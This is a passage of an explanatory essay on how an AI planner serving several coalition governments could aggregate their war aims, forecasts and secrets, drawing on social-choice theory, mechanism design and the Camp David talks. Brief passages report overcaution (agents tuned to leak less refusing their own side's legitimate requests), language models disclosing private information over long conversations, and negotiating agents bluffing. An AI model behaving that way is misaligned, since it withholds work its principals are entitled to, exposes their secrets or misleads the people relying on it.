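The planner could report that it has found no acceptable plan and explain why. In the example, it would say that W fails only because C is 10 points short, and R only because A is 10 points short. This is useful to ministers, who, unlike the planner, can offer a treaty, change their minds, or persuade a parliament to accept less. Reporting the failure also leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove.

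A planner that returned every disagreement to its governments would delay decisions and save them little trouble, and they might soon stop using it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, argues that two nations considering sharing a powerful AI system are more likely to give up and obtain separate ones if bargaining over its policy is difficult or complicated.

The planner also needs instructions for what to do while ministers talk, because the war continues. If it continues an offensive meant to disarm the enemy, A can get what it wants by prolonging the talks. If all operations stop, A has the most to lose from delay, and B and C can take their time. NATO's 90-day limit in Libya would have ended the operation if its members had deadlocked. A coalition could tell its planner to defend the current front and start no new attacks for a fixed number of days. This would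 still help some partners more than others, because the enemy could use the time to dig in on A's land.

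## When partners expect different things from further fighting

So far, the partners in the example have agreed on how likely each plan is to work. When they disagree, a planner needs a rule for handling their forecasts as well as their demands. It could give each partner a fixed weight and let each partner judge every plan by its own forecast. Critch and Russell prove that this can leave both partners worse off, by their own forecasts, than a plan that changes the weights as events unfold.

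### A bet inside the plan

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who have not yet seen it. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, because each sees a 90% chance of getting 30.

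No fixed weights would make the robot do this. If Alice had less than a third of the weight, the robot would always give Bob the whole cake. If she had more than two-thirds, it would always give her the whole cake, and in between it would always cut the cake in half.

The theorem describes every policy that is Pareto-optimal when each partner judges by its own forecast. For two partners, A and B, the planner must at each step choose the action that maximises this sum:

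w_A × P_A(o | a) × E_A(U_A) + w_B × P_B(o | a) × E_B(U_B)

- w_A and w_B are the starting weights. They are zero or more, add up to 1, and stay fixed once the partners have approved the policy.
- o is everything the planner has observed so far, and a is everything it has done.
- P_A(o | a) is the probability that A's original forecast gave to those observations, taking the planner's actions as given.
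- U_A is A's utility. E_A(U_A) is the utility that A would now expect from the proposed action, using its own beliefs and assuming that the planner keeps to the policy afterwards.
- P_B, U_B and E_B are the same quantities for B.

A partner therefore gains or loses weight according to how well its forecasts fit events. With more partners, the sum has one term for each. If they all make the same forecasts, the probabilities are equal and drop out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

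Suppose C has withdrawn, and A and B must choose between restoring the border (R) and removing the enemy's regime (X). A values R at 60 and X at 100, while B values R at 90 and X at 30. A thinks there is an 80% chance that the enemy's army will collapse by month three, and B thinks the chance is 20%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a collapse would not change how much either partner values R or X.

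They give the planner equal starting weights and have it choose at the end of month three. If the army has collapsed, the planner multiplies A's 0.5 by 0.8 and B's 0.5 by 0.2. This gives 0.4 and 0.1, which it rescales to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. If the army has held, A's weight is 0.2 and B's is 0.8.

| By month three | A's weight | B's weight | Weighted value of R | Weighted value of X | Choice |
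|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy has collapsed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 66 | 86 | X |
| The enemy has held | 0.2 | 0.8 | 84 | 44 | R |

At the start, A expects 92 from this plan and B expects 78, each by its own forecast. A coin toss between R and X would give A only 80 and B only 60. Both do better under the plan because each gives up influence in the case it thinks unlikely. If the lottery's odds did not depend on the collapse, X would need an 80% chance for A to expect 92, and B would then expect only 42.

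The planner would make the same two choices for any starting weight on A between about 27% and 86%, so the starting weights need not be equal. But B would still prefer a planner that always chose R, which is what a starting weight on A below about 27% would produce. That planner would give B 90, and nothing in the theorem implies that B should accept less.

Critch concedes that the result is a little counterintuitive, because a partner that predicts well gets more say over the aims as well as the forecasts. Being right about the enemy's army does not make A's war aims any better. The defence is that both partners would choose this arrangement before they knew who was right. The arrangement can also be harsh, because a government that gives an event no chance permanently loses all its weight if the event happens.

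### When the loser of the bet can leave

After a collapse, the planner chooses X and B gets 30. B would leave, because its walk-away payoff is 35. If A's walk-away payoff is still 20, A then gets 20 instead of the 60 it would have had from R.

This changes what the bet is worth at the outset. If A expects B to leave after a collapse, the plan gives A an 80% chance of 20 and a 20% chance of 60, or 28 on average. A would do much better by accepting R from the start. B expects 79 if it plans to abandon the bet after losing, slightly more than the 78 it expects from honouring it.

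Critch and Russell say such a contract helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. B's parliament can bring its troops home, because no court can hold B to the contract as it could a company. Critch also lists the partners' alternatives to an agreement among the things the theorem leaves out.

The partners might keep to a smaller bet. If A gave B 6 points after a collapse, A would have 94 and B 36, so B would stay. At the outset A would expect about 87 and B about 79, and both would still prefer this to the coin toss. But A would have to keep its promise just when the enemy had collapsed and it needed B least, so B might insist on receiving something in advance, such as control of a port or money held by a third country.

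### Backing one offensive for opposite reasons

Different forecasts can also produce agreement. Suppose A and B are choosing between two campaigns. The slow campaign would restore the border and disarm the enemy (W), which A values at 85 and B at 70. The other, an offensive against the enemy's main army, would end either in the fall of the regime (X) or in an enemy offer to return to the border (R). A thinks the regime has an 80% chance of falling and B thinks it has a 20% chance. A therefore expects a value of 92 from the offensive and B expects 78, so both vote for it.

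The partners agree on the offensive only because A expects X and B expects R. If both put the chance of X at 50%, A would expect 80 from the offensive and B 60, and both would prefer the slow campaign. No single forecast could make the offensive better for both, because A prefers it only if the chance of X is above 62.5%, and B only if that chance is below about 33%.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) defines spurious unanimity as agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons for it. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a case for building the bridge,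 because their reasons conflict.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so the duel is worthwhile only to someone who is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning. Each is at least 85% sure, so at least one must be badly wrong. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with a war that both sides agree to fight because both are confident.

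The cake example has the same problem in a milder form. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while an even split would have given them a total of 40. They prefer the bet because each is nearly sure of winning.

Gilboa and his co-authors propose that society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its forecast a weighted sum of their forecasts. A planner that worked this way would combine the partners' forecasts into one and give their values fixed weights. With equal weights, it would choose R in month three whether or not the enemy had collapsed, because R is worth 150 points in total and X only 130.

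Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a less strict condition, under which unanimity should count if at least one shared forecast could justify the choice for everyone. The offensive fails this test. So does the month-three bet when the alternative is a coin toss, since A would need the chance of a collapse to be above 50% and B would need it to be below. But the bet passes when the alternative is breaking up the coalition, because any shared estimate of that chance below about 92% would make the bet better for both partners, provided they kept to it.

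In a bet over cake, a planner can reasonably act as the parties' agent and arrange any risk they both knowingly want to take, without judging what is good for society. That is harder to justify when governments bet on a war, because soldiers and civilians who had no part in the bet bear most of the losses, and a government's confidence may be mistaken. The agreement is also unlikely to last, because once the enemy offers to return to the border, B will want to accept and A will want to press on. At a minimum, the planner should tell both governments before the offensive that they expect different results.

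### What sharing intelligence can settle

If partners disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can exchange it before they bet on anything. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people who start from the same beliefs must end up with the same forecast if their forecasts are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

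Partners can learn from each other's opinions without sharing the evidence behind them. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn that they both know holds many black balls and few white ones. Each sees only their own ball. Someone who draws a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one, and therefore that the number of white balls drawn is odd. If both report this opinion, a listener can work out that both drew white balls and that the number is even. The two people also change their minds once they hear each other's answers.

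Averaging the partners' forecasts can mislead a planner. Suppose A and B both give the enemy's collapse a 20% chance. Each then receives a report that would be four times as likely if a collapse were coming as if it were not. Each raises its estimate to 50%, so a planner that averaged them would also use 50%. That is right if both reports came from the same defector, but if the sources are independent, the two reports together justify an estimate of 80%. The planner therefore needs to know each partner's sources as well as its forecast.

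Both partners put the probability at 50%, and at that probability both prefer the slow campaign to the offensive, so even the strictest test would accept their unanimous preference. If they pooled their evidence, A would switch to the offensive and B would oppose it more strongly. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of objection to the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed. The objection is that following a unanimous preference can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information.

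Partners that share information may still disagree, because they may start from different beliefs about how an enemy behaves. One government may think that dictators fall quickly once their armies start losing, while another thinks they hold on for years. Marco Rubio and Jared Kushner reportedly differed over Russia's intentions, although they served the same president and could presumably see much of the same intelligence.

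Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own, so their method applies to the disagreement that remains after the partners have talked. Critch suggests that a partner might also accept a lower weight in exchange for intelligence. Partners should share intelligence before they fix the terms of a bet, because afterwards A would have a reason to keep B ignorant. If B came to accept A's 80% forecast, it would expect only 42 from the month-three bet and would probably refuse it.

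### Who may stop an attack

Even with identical forecasts, partners may want to give up at different times. Suppose C has returned, and all three partners are attacking a fortified port. Capturing it is worth 25 points to each. With every further month of fighting, A loses 1 point, B loses 2 and C loses 4. A loses little because the enemy would be shelling its towns anyway, while C loses more because missiles are hitting its bases. Each failed month lowers the chance of taking the port in the next one, because it suggests that the defences are stronger than the partners had hoped.

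A partner wants to continue as long as 25 times the chance of success exceeds its cost for the month. A therefore wants to stop when the chance drops below 4%, B below 8% and C below 16%. Each partner needs to look only one month ahead, because if this month is not worth fighting, no later month will be.

If we can add the partners' points together, each month of fighting loses the coalition 7 points and success gains it 75. The coalition therefore does best to stop when the chance of success in the coming month falls below about 9.3%. Suppose the chances in successive months are 20%, 17%, 14%, 11%, 9%, 7%, 5% and 3%. The table shows, in rounded figures, what each partner expects at the start under three rules if no partner leaves.

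| Rule for stopping | Longest attack | Chance of taking the port | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one partner may stop it | 2 months | 34% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| Two of the three must agree | 5 months | 54% | 9.9 | 6.4 | −0.7 | 15.5 |
| All three must agree | 7 months | 59% | 10.3 | 5.9 | −3.0 | 13.3 |

If any one partner may stop the attack, C ends it after two months, while A and B still have a lot to gain. If all must agree to stop, A can keep it going for seven months, and C would have done better to stay out. Majority rule comes close to the best possible total of 15.6, which the coalition would reach by stopping after four months.

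That is partly luck, because a majority vote among three partners follows the middle one, B, whatever the war costs the other two. If C's monthly cost were 14 instead of 4, the attack would be worthwhile for the coalition only while the chance was above about 23%, so it should never begin. But A and B would still outvote C and keep the attack going for five months. If A, as lead partner, also had a veto over stopping, the attack would last seven months, the same as if all three had to agree to stop.

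### How one exit can empty a coalition

C does not have to accept the result of a vote. In month three the chance of success is 14%, so C expects to gain 3.5 points and lose 4 by fighting on. Suppose it withdraws, gives up its share of any later success, and leaves A and B to split its losses equally.

| Partners still fighting | A's monthly cost | B's monthly cost | A stops below | B stops below |
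|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 4% | 8% |
| A and B | 3 | 4 | 12% | 16% |
| A alone | 7 | – | 28% | – |

B would have fought on until the chance fell below 8%, but it now wants to stop below 16%, so at 14% it leaves too. A then has to carry the whole cost of 7 and would need a 28% chance to continue. The attack ends in month three, when C would have stopped it if given the right. Whether the partners agreed on majority rule or unanimity, the freedom to leave gives C the same power as a right to stop the attack.

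A and B could prevent this by compensating C for staying. In month three C needs only half a point, while A expects to gain 2.5 points and B 1.5. In month four C needs 1.25 points, which A and B's combined gain still covers. By month five C needs 1.75 points, but A and B together expect to gain only 1.5. Compensation would therefore keep the coalition together for four months, and the attack would end at the best time for the three as a whole.

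The cascade depends on several assumptions. If the other partners can't replace C's bases at all, the chance of success also falls and the coalition breaks up even faster. C has a reason to leave sooner if it would still benefit from a victory after going home, as a neighbour well might. But governments fear the anger of allies they desert, which the example leaves out. Most partners in Weisiger's figures stay in a war to the end, so cascades must be less common than the arithmetic suggests.

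An exit can also make a war longer. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2024) studies organisations that test a policy while members are free to join or leave. Failures make everyone more pessimistic, but they also drive out the most cautious members. The optimists who remain may continue for too long, and in some cases forever, despite mounting evidence against the policy. The same would happen at the port if C's departure left the others no worse off. B would leave in month six, and A would fight alone until the chance fell below 4%.

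### Waiting for a better offer

A coalition also stops fighting when it accepts an offer of peace. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) models a committee that considers random proposals one at a time. Members can only accept a proposal or wait for the next, and the committee stops when enough of them accept.

Suppose a mediator brings one offer a month, and each of three partners finds half of the offers acceptable, independently of the others. All three will accept only one offer in eight, so they can expect to wait eight months, compared with two months if a majority is enough. The difference would be smaller in practice, because partners who expect a long wait become less demanding. But Compte and Jehiel find that requiring unanimity still causes harmful delay in large committees, even if the members are very patient. A lower requirement speeds up the decision but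 can allow proposals that are worse for the group as a whole. *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004), an earlier paper, finds the same trade-off between better outcomes and faster ones.

In Compte and Jehiel's model of large committees, the best majority requirement is the share of members who would typically gain more from a proposal than the average member. If gains and losses are symmetrical around the average, this is a simple majority. In *Bargaining and Majority Rules* (2010), they add that when proposals differ in only one respect, at most two members determine the outcome, whatever majority the committee requires. If peace offers differed only in where the border ran, a planner might need to watch just two governments.

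Coalitions are smaller than these committees, so one unusual partner has a large effect on the average. An outvoted partner may also be able to keep the enemy fighting, whereas an outvoted committee member has to live with the decision. Majority rule would therefore save time only if the outvoted partner stopped fighting too.

### Fighting to find out

At the port, the partners received only bad news until they succeeded or gave up. More often, an army keeps fighting partly to learn something, such as how strong the enemy is. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models a group that spends resources to gather information about an uncertain fact and has a rule for when to stop. The group learns too little if any member can stop the search alone, and may learn too much if all members must agree to stop.

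Even then, members search for longer than any of them would choose alone only if they fail to coordinate. This is because each expects to share control over what follows, so further information is worth less to it than to a sole decision-maker. In general, giving more groups of members the power to stop the search reduces how much everyone learns.

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) models a group that votes repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. Each member learns whether the risky option is good for them only when the group tries it. In a coalition, the safe option might be a ceasefire on the present line, and the risky one an offensive that could recover A's towns or expose C to years of missile attacks.

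Sharing power makes members less willing to experiment for two reasons. A member that turns out to lose may be unable to stop the experiment because the winners have a majority and want to continue, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. A member that turns out to win may see the others end the experiment, which he calls winner frustration. If C fears that A and B will keep the offensive going for their own benefit, it may oppose even a trial that would help the coalition as a whole. In Strulovici's main model, groups under majority rule always give up sooner than would be best for all members together. But groups may continue for too long if the experiment can produce sudden bad news, as battles often do.

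No fixed voting rule is best in every situation. Requiring unanimity for the risky option removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse, and requiring unanimity for the safe option does the opposite. Strulovici proposes starting with a low vote requirement for continuing the risky option and raising it on a schedule the members agree on at the start. If the risky option is good for the group, more members should have benefited from it as time passes, so it should be able to win more votes.

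At the port, the partners could require two of three votes to continue during the first four months and all three afterwards. If nobody left early, C would end the attack before month five, which is the best time to stop. But the partners could write this schedule only if they knew the costs and chances in advance. NATO's renewals in Libya needed unanimity from the start, so the requirement never rose.

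People may also vote differently from what the models predict. In a laboratory test inspired by Strulovici's work, *Collective experimentation* found that groups did better under simple majority rule than under the rule that theory favoured, which allowed no votes partway through an experiment.

Shifting weights can also limit an attack when the partners disagree about its chances. Suppose C has left without adding to the others' burden. A is convinced that the monthly chance of taking the port will stay at 20%, and B that it will stay at 5%. Based on these forecasts, A would keep attacking until the port fell, while B would never start. If they begin with equal weights under Critch and Russell's formula, A loses influence with each failure because it thought failure less likely than B did. A's weight falls to 26% after six failed months, and the planner stops the attack after ten.

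B would expect to lose about 6 points from those ten months, so it would want something in return for taking part. A would have to accept a halt it still considered a mistake, but could fight on alone if it had kept control of its own army.

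## False demands and guarded secrets

So far, the planner has treated each partner's numbers as true. But a government that knows how the planner uses its numbers can often get a better outcome for itself by reporting false ones. Honest reports also reveal secrets that the enemy, or the government's own partners, could use against it.

### How A could lie and how C could answer

If A, B and C have their original values and report them honestly, a planner that adds up the reports with equal weights chooses restoring the border (R) over disarming the enemy (W) by 230 to 195. If A reports that R is worth 0 to it instead of 60, W wins by 195 to 170, and A gets 85 instead of 60. C would rather leave the coalition than accept W, so it might leave, or it might lie in return. If C reports W as worth 0, W's total falls to 155 and R wins again.

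Neither has any reason to stop there. On a scale from 0 to 100, A would give W and X 100 and R 0, while B and C would do the reverse. The reports then amount to a vote, which R wins by two to one. The coalition still restores the border, but the numbers no longer measure how strongly each partner feels, which was the reason for asking for them.

A planner that keeps to the common set gives partners a reason to tell a different lie. A's true walk-away payoff is 20, but if A claims 65, it appears to reject R, which gives it 60. C rejects W and X, so the planner finds no ending that all three accept. C would get 80 from R but only 50 if the coalition broke up, so it may agree to W in return for compensation, or help compensate A for accepting R.

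Such payments can make the lie very profitable. Suppose the partners choose R and use money to split the gain over their reported walk-away payoffs equally. A ends up with about 62 points if it is honest and about 92 if it claims 65, at its partners' expense.

The bluff is risky, because A gets 20 instead of 60 if the others refuse and the coalition breaks up. If A wants W, the bluff is worthwhile only if A thinks the others are more than 62% likely to give in. B and C would find A's claim hard to check, since a secret offer from the enemy could have raised A's walk-away payoff.

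### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

No cleverer formula can remove the problem completely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, who published his own proof in 1975, considered rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule picks one outcome from the partners' reported rankings, without using chance.
- At least three outcomes can win.
- The partners may rank the outcomes in any order.
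- No partner is a dictator, who always gets its favourite among the outcomes that can win.

Under every such rule, there is at least one situation in which some partner gets an outcome it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

Gibbard's proof also covers procedures that use scores, sealed offers or rounds of objections. Unless one partner dictates or only two outcomes are possible, no deterministic procedure can guarantee every partner a best move that doesn't depend on what the others do. This result therefore applies to weighted sums and Nash's product, even though Arrow's theorem doesn't. It also applies to the common-set rule, because "no agreement" counts as an outcome.

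The theorem implies that lying helps in at least one situation, not that it usually helps, and a partner may not know when it is in such a situation. A can choose a useful lie only if it has a fair idea of what B and C will report, which allies who share intelligence may well have.

If the only question were whether to stop or continue, majority voting would give no partner a reason to lie. But lying can pay when a series of such votes chooses among three endings. In the voting cycle described earlier, A ranks the endings X, R, S. If the partners vote first on X against R and then put the winner against S, honest voting leads to S, A's last choice. If A instead votes for R in the first round, R wins both rounds. R is B's first choice, so a lie can help another partner.

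Adding a lottery doesn't help much. *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to rules that include one. One method that gives partners no reason to lie is to draw a partner at random and adopt its favourite ending. With the original numbers, this gives R two times in three and X otherwise. If X came up, B and C would leave.

### Choosing the middle aim

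A coalition may be able to drop the condition that partners can rank the endings in any order. In the original example, the endings lie along one line of aims, so the planner can ask each partner only for its favourite and choose the median, which is R.

No partner can gain by lying under this rule. A wants a larger aim than R, but it has already named the largest, so it cannot raise the median by asking for more. A partner can move the median only by naming an aim on the opposite side of it from the one it truly prefers, and that moves the result further from what it wants. If C left, A and B could agree to adopt the smaller of their two aims. Neither could gain by lying under that rule either, but it would always favour the less ambitious partner.

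A could still name its favourite honestly and threaten to leave unless the coalition fights for W. The rule also works only if the possible endings lie on that single line. If the partners must settle both a border and a security guarantee, the planner could take the median on each issue separately, which works if what a partner wants on one doesn't depend on the other. But A might give up land only in return for a strong guarantee, and then it may again have a reason to lie.

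### Payments that make honesty pay

If partners value money alike, the planner can charge them for the effects of their reports. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids affect whether they win but not what they pay if they do, so they may as well bid their true values. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to other group decisions.

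In the coalition's version, the planner chooses the ending with the largest reported total, then charges each partner the number of points its report makes the others lose. If the partners report honestly, it chooses R. C owes 5 points because without C the planner would have chosen W, which gives A and B a total of 155 points instead of 150. A and B owe nothing because the planner would still have chosen R if either one were absent.

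If A reports R as worth 0, the planner chooses W, and B and C get 110 points instead of 170. A owes the 60-point difference. W is worth 85 to A, so A is left with 25. It would have had 60 if it had reported honestly.

In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) wrote that he knew of nobody who had used the general process in real commerce. Several of his reasons apply more strongly to states.

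One problem is that honesty weakens a party's position in later negotiations. Suppose a builder wins a contract by reporting its true cost of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. Banks and unions then know that the builder has $50 million to spare, and they bargain for a share of it. A government that revealed how much its border was worth to it would face the same problem in every later negotiation, including those with the enemy.

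Budgets are another obstacle. Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a radio licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. A, whose land the enemy occupies, may care most about the war but have the least money.

Partners can also collude. If B reports R as worth 96 instead of 90, C no longer owes anything, and B still pays nothing. C could reward B for the lie, and both would gain. Even without collusion, the coalition would have to send C's 5-point payment somewhere other than to A or B, because they might otherwise have a reason to exaggerate their reports to raise it.

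Wars also involve a long series of decisions, and Rothkopf points out that a process that rewards honesty once may not do so when repeated. Even if these problems could be solved, no court could make a sovereign state pay, and ministers would struggle to explain to voters why they were paying a fine for stating their war aims honestly.

### Inferring aims from costly acts

A planner could ignore what governments report and infer their aims from actions that put their own resources at risk, such as committing troops. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) models a robot that serves several people without knowing what they want. The people act first and live with the results of their own actions. The robot watches them and then tries to maximise the sum of what they value.

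If the people care little about the first stage, Gibbard's theorem applies and they may act misleadingly. The researchers simulated two people and a robot on a small grid and calculated the second person's best behaviour. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two wanted similar things, but when their wishes clashed, that person did better by acting against their own preferences to influence the robot.

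Misleading the robot becomes less attractive as people's own actions matter more to them. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that honesty is always best once the smallest loss a person could suffer from acting against their own wishes exceeds the most they could gain by misleading the robot. Smaller losses still reduce the incentive to mislead it. In one example, three voters choose among three options by plurality. One-third of the possible sets of preferences can give a voter a reason to vote dishonestly when the vote has no direct effect on that voter, but only one-ninth can when the voter's own choice matters to them as much as the robot's.

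In the follow-up's grid simulation, however, the second person became honest only when their own actions mattered to them more than 100 times as much as the robot's. In a coalition, the planner's actions would probably matter more to a partner than the partner's own, because the choice between restoring a border and overthrowing a government matters far more than where one partner sends a division.

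Partners' actions also reveal their favourite endings more clearly than the compromises they would accept. Suppose C has left. A pushes for X and B for R, but the ending with the largest total for the two of them is W, which is neither's favourite. A planner that only watched them might never consider W. In both papers, Fickinger and co-authors propose a solution in which the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it, so the person has to move on to their next preference. But governments cannot try out one ending of a war after another.

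Troop commitments also reflect a government's resources. The follow-up warns that willingness to pay is a poor guide to what people value when their wealth is unequal. B might send a division it can easily spare, while A has no division left to send. Once governments learn that the planner is counting troops, they may also send some for show. Their conduct before the planner existed would be harder to fake, but it might not reflect what they want now. Fickinger's teams describe their test problems as fairly simple and the general problem as open.

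### Why the lowest terms are worth stealing

If the partners reported honestly, the planner's files would contain each one's lowest acceptable terms. In the example, only A rejects stopping now (S), and only by 10 points. An enemy that read the files would know it could return a few villages, worth slightly more than 10 points to A, and refuse to give up anything else. All three partners would prefer R, but each would rather accept that offer than see the coalition break up.

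Partners could also exploit the files. Restoring the border (R) is worth 80 points to C, which would stay in the coalition for anything above 50. If A and B knew this, they could get C to give up almost 30 points in exchange for R.

Leaders sometimes tell a mediator what they will not say in public. William Quandt, an adviser to President Jimmy Carter, recalls an example in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40*. In early 1977 Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, faced a hard election. He told Carter that he would not reveal his bottom line in public, but that his only interest in the West Bank was security, not sovereignty.

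### One planner that sees everything

A single planner with every government's values, forecasts and intelligence could find agreements that nobody else would, such as the payment to C that makes W acceptable when A's walk-away payoff is 70.

The planner would also be a target for theft because it would hold every partner's secrets. Yang and colleagues note that a shared agent may observe more than any of the people it serves, and they found that language models disclosed more private information as conversations went on. The planner could also give secrets away without disclosing a file. If it proposes 11 points for C, the other partners can infer roughly how little C would accept. Telling ministers exactly how far each plan falls short would also show A where to stop bargaining.

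The partners would all have to trust the company that built the system, the state that hosts it and the officials who can read its records. They would also have to trust that the lead partner has no private channel. The American order in 2009 to keep a war assessment from NATO's secretary general suggests how hard that would be. Governments that doubted the system would send it false or incomplete numbers, and the planner would use them to recommend plans with high confidence.

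Cryptography could reduce the need for trust by letting computers work out a result without showing anyone the inputs. In 2007 Rothkopf thought it might hide bids in a simple Vickrey auction, but he knew of no practical method for the general process. Even a perfect method would not stop governments from lying, and everyone would still see the result and could draw conclusions from it.

### An agent for each government, with a mediator between them

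Each government could instead have its own agent, which would know only that government's terms and would talk to a mediator. The mediator would learn only what the agents told it, so someone who broke into one agent would get only one government's secrets. Each government would still need to trust its own agent not to concede or reveal too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, found that making language-model agents leak less also made them refuse more of their own side's legitimate requests.

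The mediator's discretion can encourage honesty. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states, each of which knows whether it is strong or weak. The mediator meets each in private and can only make recommendations.

Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100, and war would destroy 30 of it. A strong state would take the remaining 70 from a weak one, while equals would share it. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak. The best mediator in their model would then act as follows:

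| What the states tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both are weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One is strong, one weak | Proposes 70 to 30 in five cases out of eight, and an equal split in three |
| Both are strong | Proposes an equal split half the time; otherwise gives up, and they fight |

A strong state that is offered half accepts, because it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak and on average would do no better by fighting. A weak state can admit its weakness to the mediator because the other side may never learn of it, and pretending to be strong risks a war it would lose. War follows in one case in eight. It would follow in one in five if the mediator's proposals always revealed who was weak, because the mediator would have to give up more often to keep weak states honest. Hörner and colleagues prove that their mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator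 who can enforce a settlement.

The gain from private mediation may not carry over to coalition partners. They are not threatening to fight each other, and their secrets often concern what they value or how much more war they can stand. Hörner and colleagues point out that private mediation had no advantage over direct talks in a similar model where the secret is each side's cost of fighting. Private mediation might help more when a partner is hiding its army's weakness.

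Mediation also worked less well with real people. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, had pairs of participants divide a resource, either by talking directly or through a computer that followed the best mediation rules. Participants were more willing to admit weakness to the computer, but they reached peace no more often. Even a little lying undermines the scheme. If some players who claim to be strong are really weak, a truly strong player who is offered half has more reason to fight. The participants' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only slightly but led to many more conflicts.

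Researchers are now testing language models as mediators, though in much easier disputes. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each side before they meet, and compares how well the system and a human mediator prepare people for a conflict between roommates. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests whether models can help two speakers in a cross-cultural disagreement. One of its mediators reads the finished conversation, chooses the best moment to step in and writes a single remark. Roommates have much less to hide than governments at war, and a mediator that reads a finished conversation does not have to decide whose secrets to keep.

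The main danger with separate agents is that they bluff as skillfully as diplomats. If A's agent falsely claims a walk-away payoff of 65, the mediator may report that no agreement exists even though all three governments would have accepted R.

### One draft and a list of objections

In the third design, the mediator circulates one draft, collects objections and revises the text, repeating this until nobody objects or it gives up. It never asks for anyone's lowest terms. The best-known example is the Camp David summit of September 1978, where Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Egypt and Israel were enemies rather than coalition partners, but both depended on a mediator they could walk away from.

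The leaders argued so fiercely in the first few days that they stopped speaking to each other. DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement"* recounts that Carter then took proposals to each leader in turn, while American officials met the two delegations separately. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted a text on 9 September, according to the Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*. Carter wrote a draft on the Sinai himself. On the surviving copy, he replaced "six" months with "three" as the earliest date for an interim Israeli withdrawal and crossed out a reference to diplomatic, economic and cultural relations.

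Sadat was willing to sign far more than his delegation's objections suggested, and he let Carter know it. On 6 September he presented a plan so tough that Carter thought it would doom the talks, then gave Carter a three-page memo of concessions that Egypt would accept, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. Sadat also dealt with the Americans without telling his own delegation, which continued to take a hard line (Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*).

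Carter passed some of this on to Begin. *The Prime Minister Reports on his conversation with President Carter*, an Israeli record from the Center for Israel Education, shows that he listed the terms he estimated Egypt would accept, the first being that there would be no Palestinian state. A mediator may have to reveal something like this to keep the talks alive, but doing so makes it riskier to confide in him again. Begin already had doubts about Carter. Quandt says in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* that Begin knew Carter got on well with Sadat and was closer to Egypt's position on several issues.

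Ten days into the summit, Carter sent both leaders a message suggesting a respectable way to end what looked like a failure, according to DocsTeach. They signed two framework agreements two days later.

A planner that used this method strictly would hold fewer secrets than Carter did, and the partners would mainly have to trust it to draft fairly. But enough objections can still reveal a lot. If a series of drafts changed only C's compensation, seven honest answers would show the least C would accept, to within one point on a scale of 100. Gibbard's theorem also covers this procedure, so partners can sometimes gain by objecting to drafts they would accept. The mediator may then give up too early, or get past the last objection by making the text so vague that the partners are still disagreeing about it when the enemy asks for terms.

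The method is also slow, so a coalition could use it to agree on an end state, which should rarely change, but not to decide every month whether to continue an attack. If the governments gave the planner only the agreed text, a thief would learn little about what each would settle for. But the planner could not work out that 11 points for C would save the coalition, so the governments would have to discover that themselves.

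## How present AI systems serve several principals

The planner in the example always keeps A's demands separate from B's and applies whatever rule its designers chose. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, do both less reliably. Militaries already use them to draft plans, so governments would probably build a shared planner around one.

### Orders that conflict

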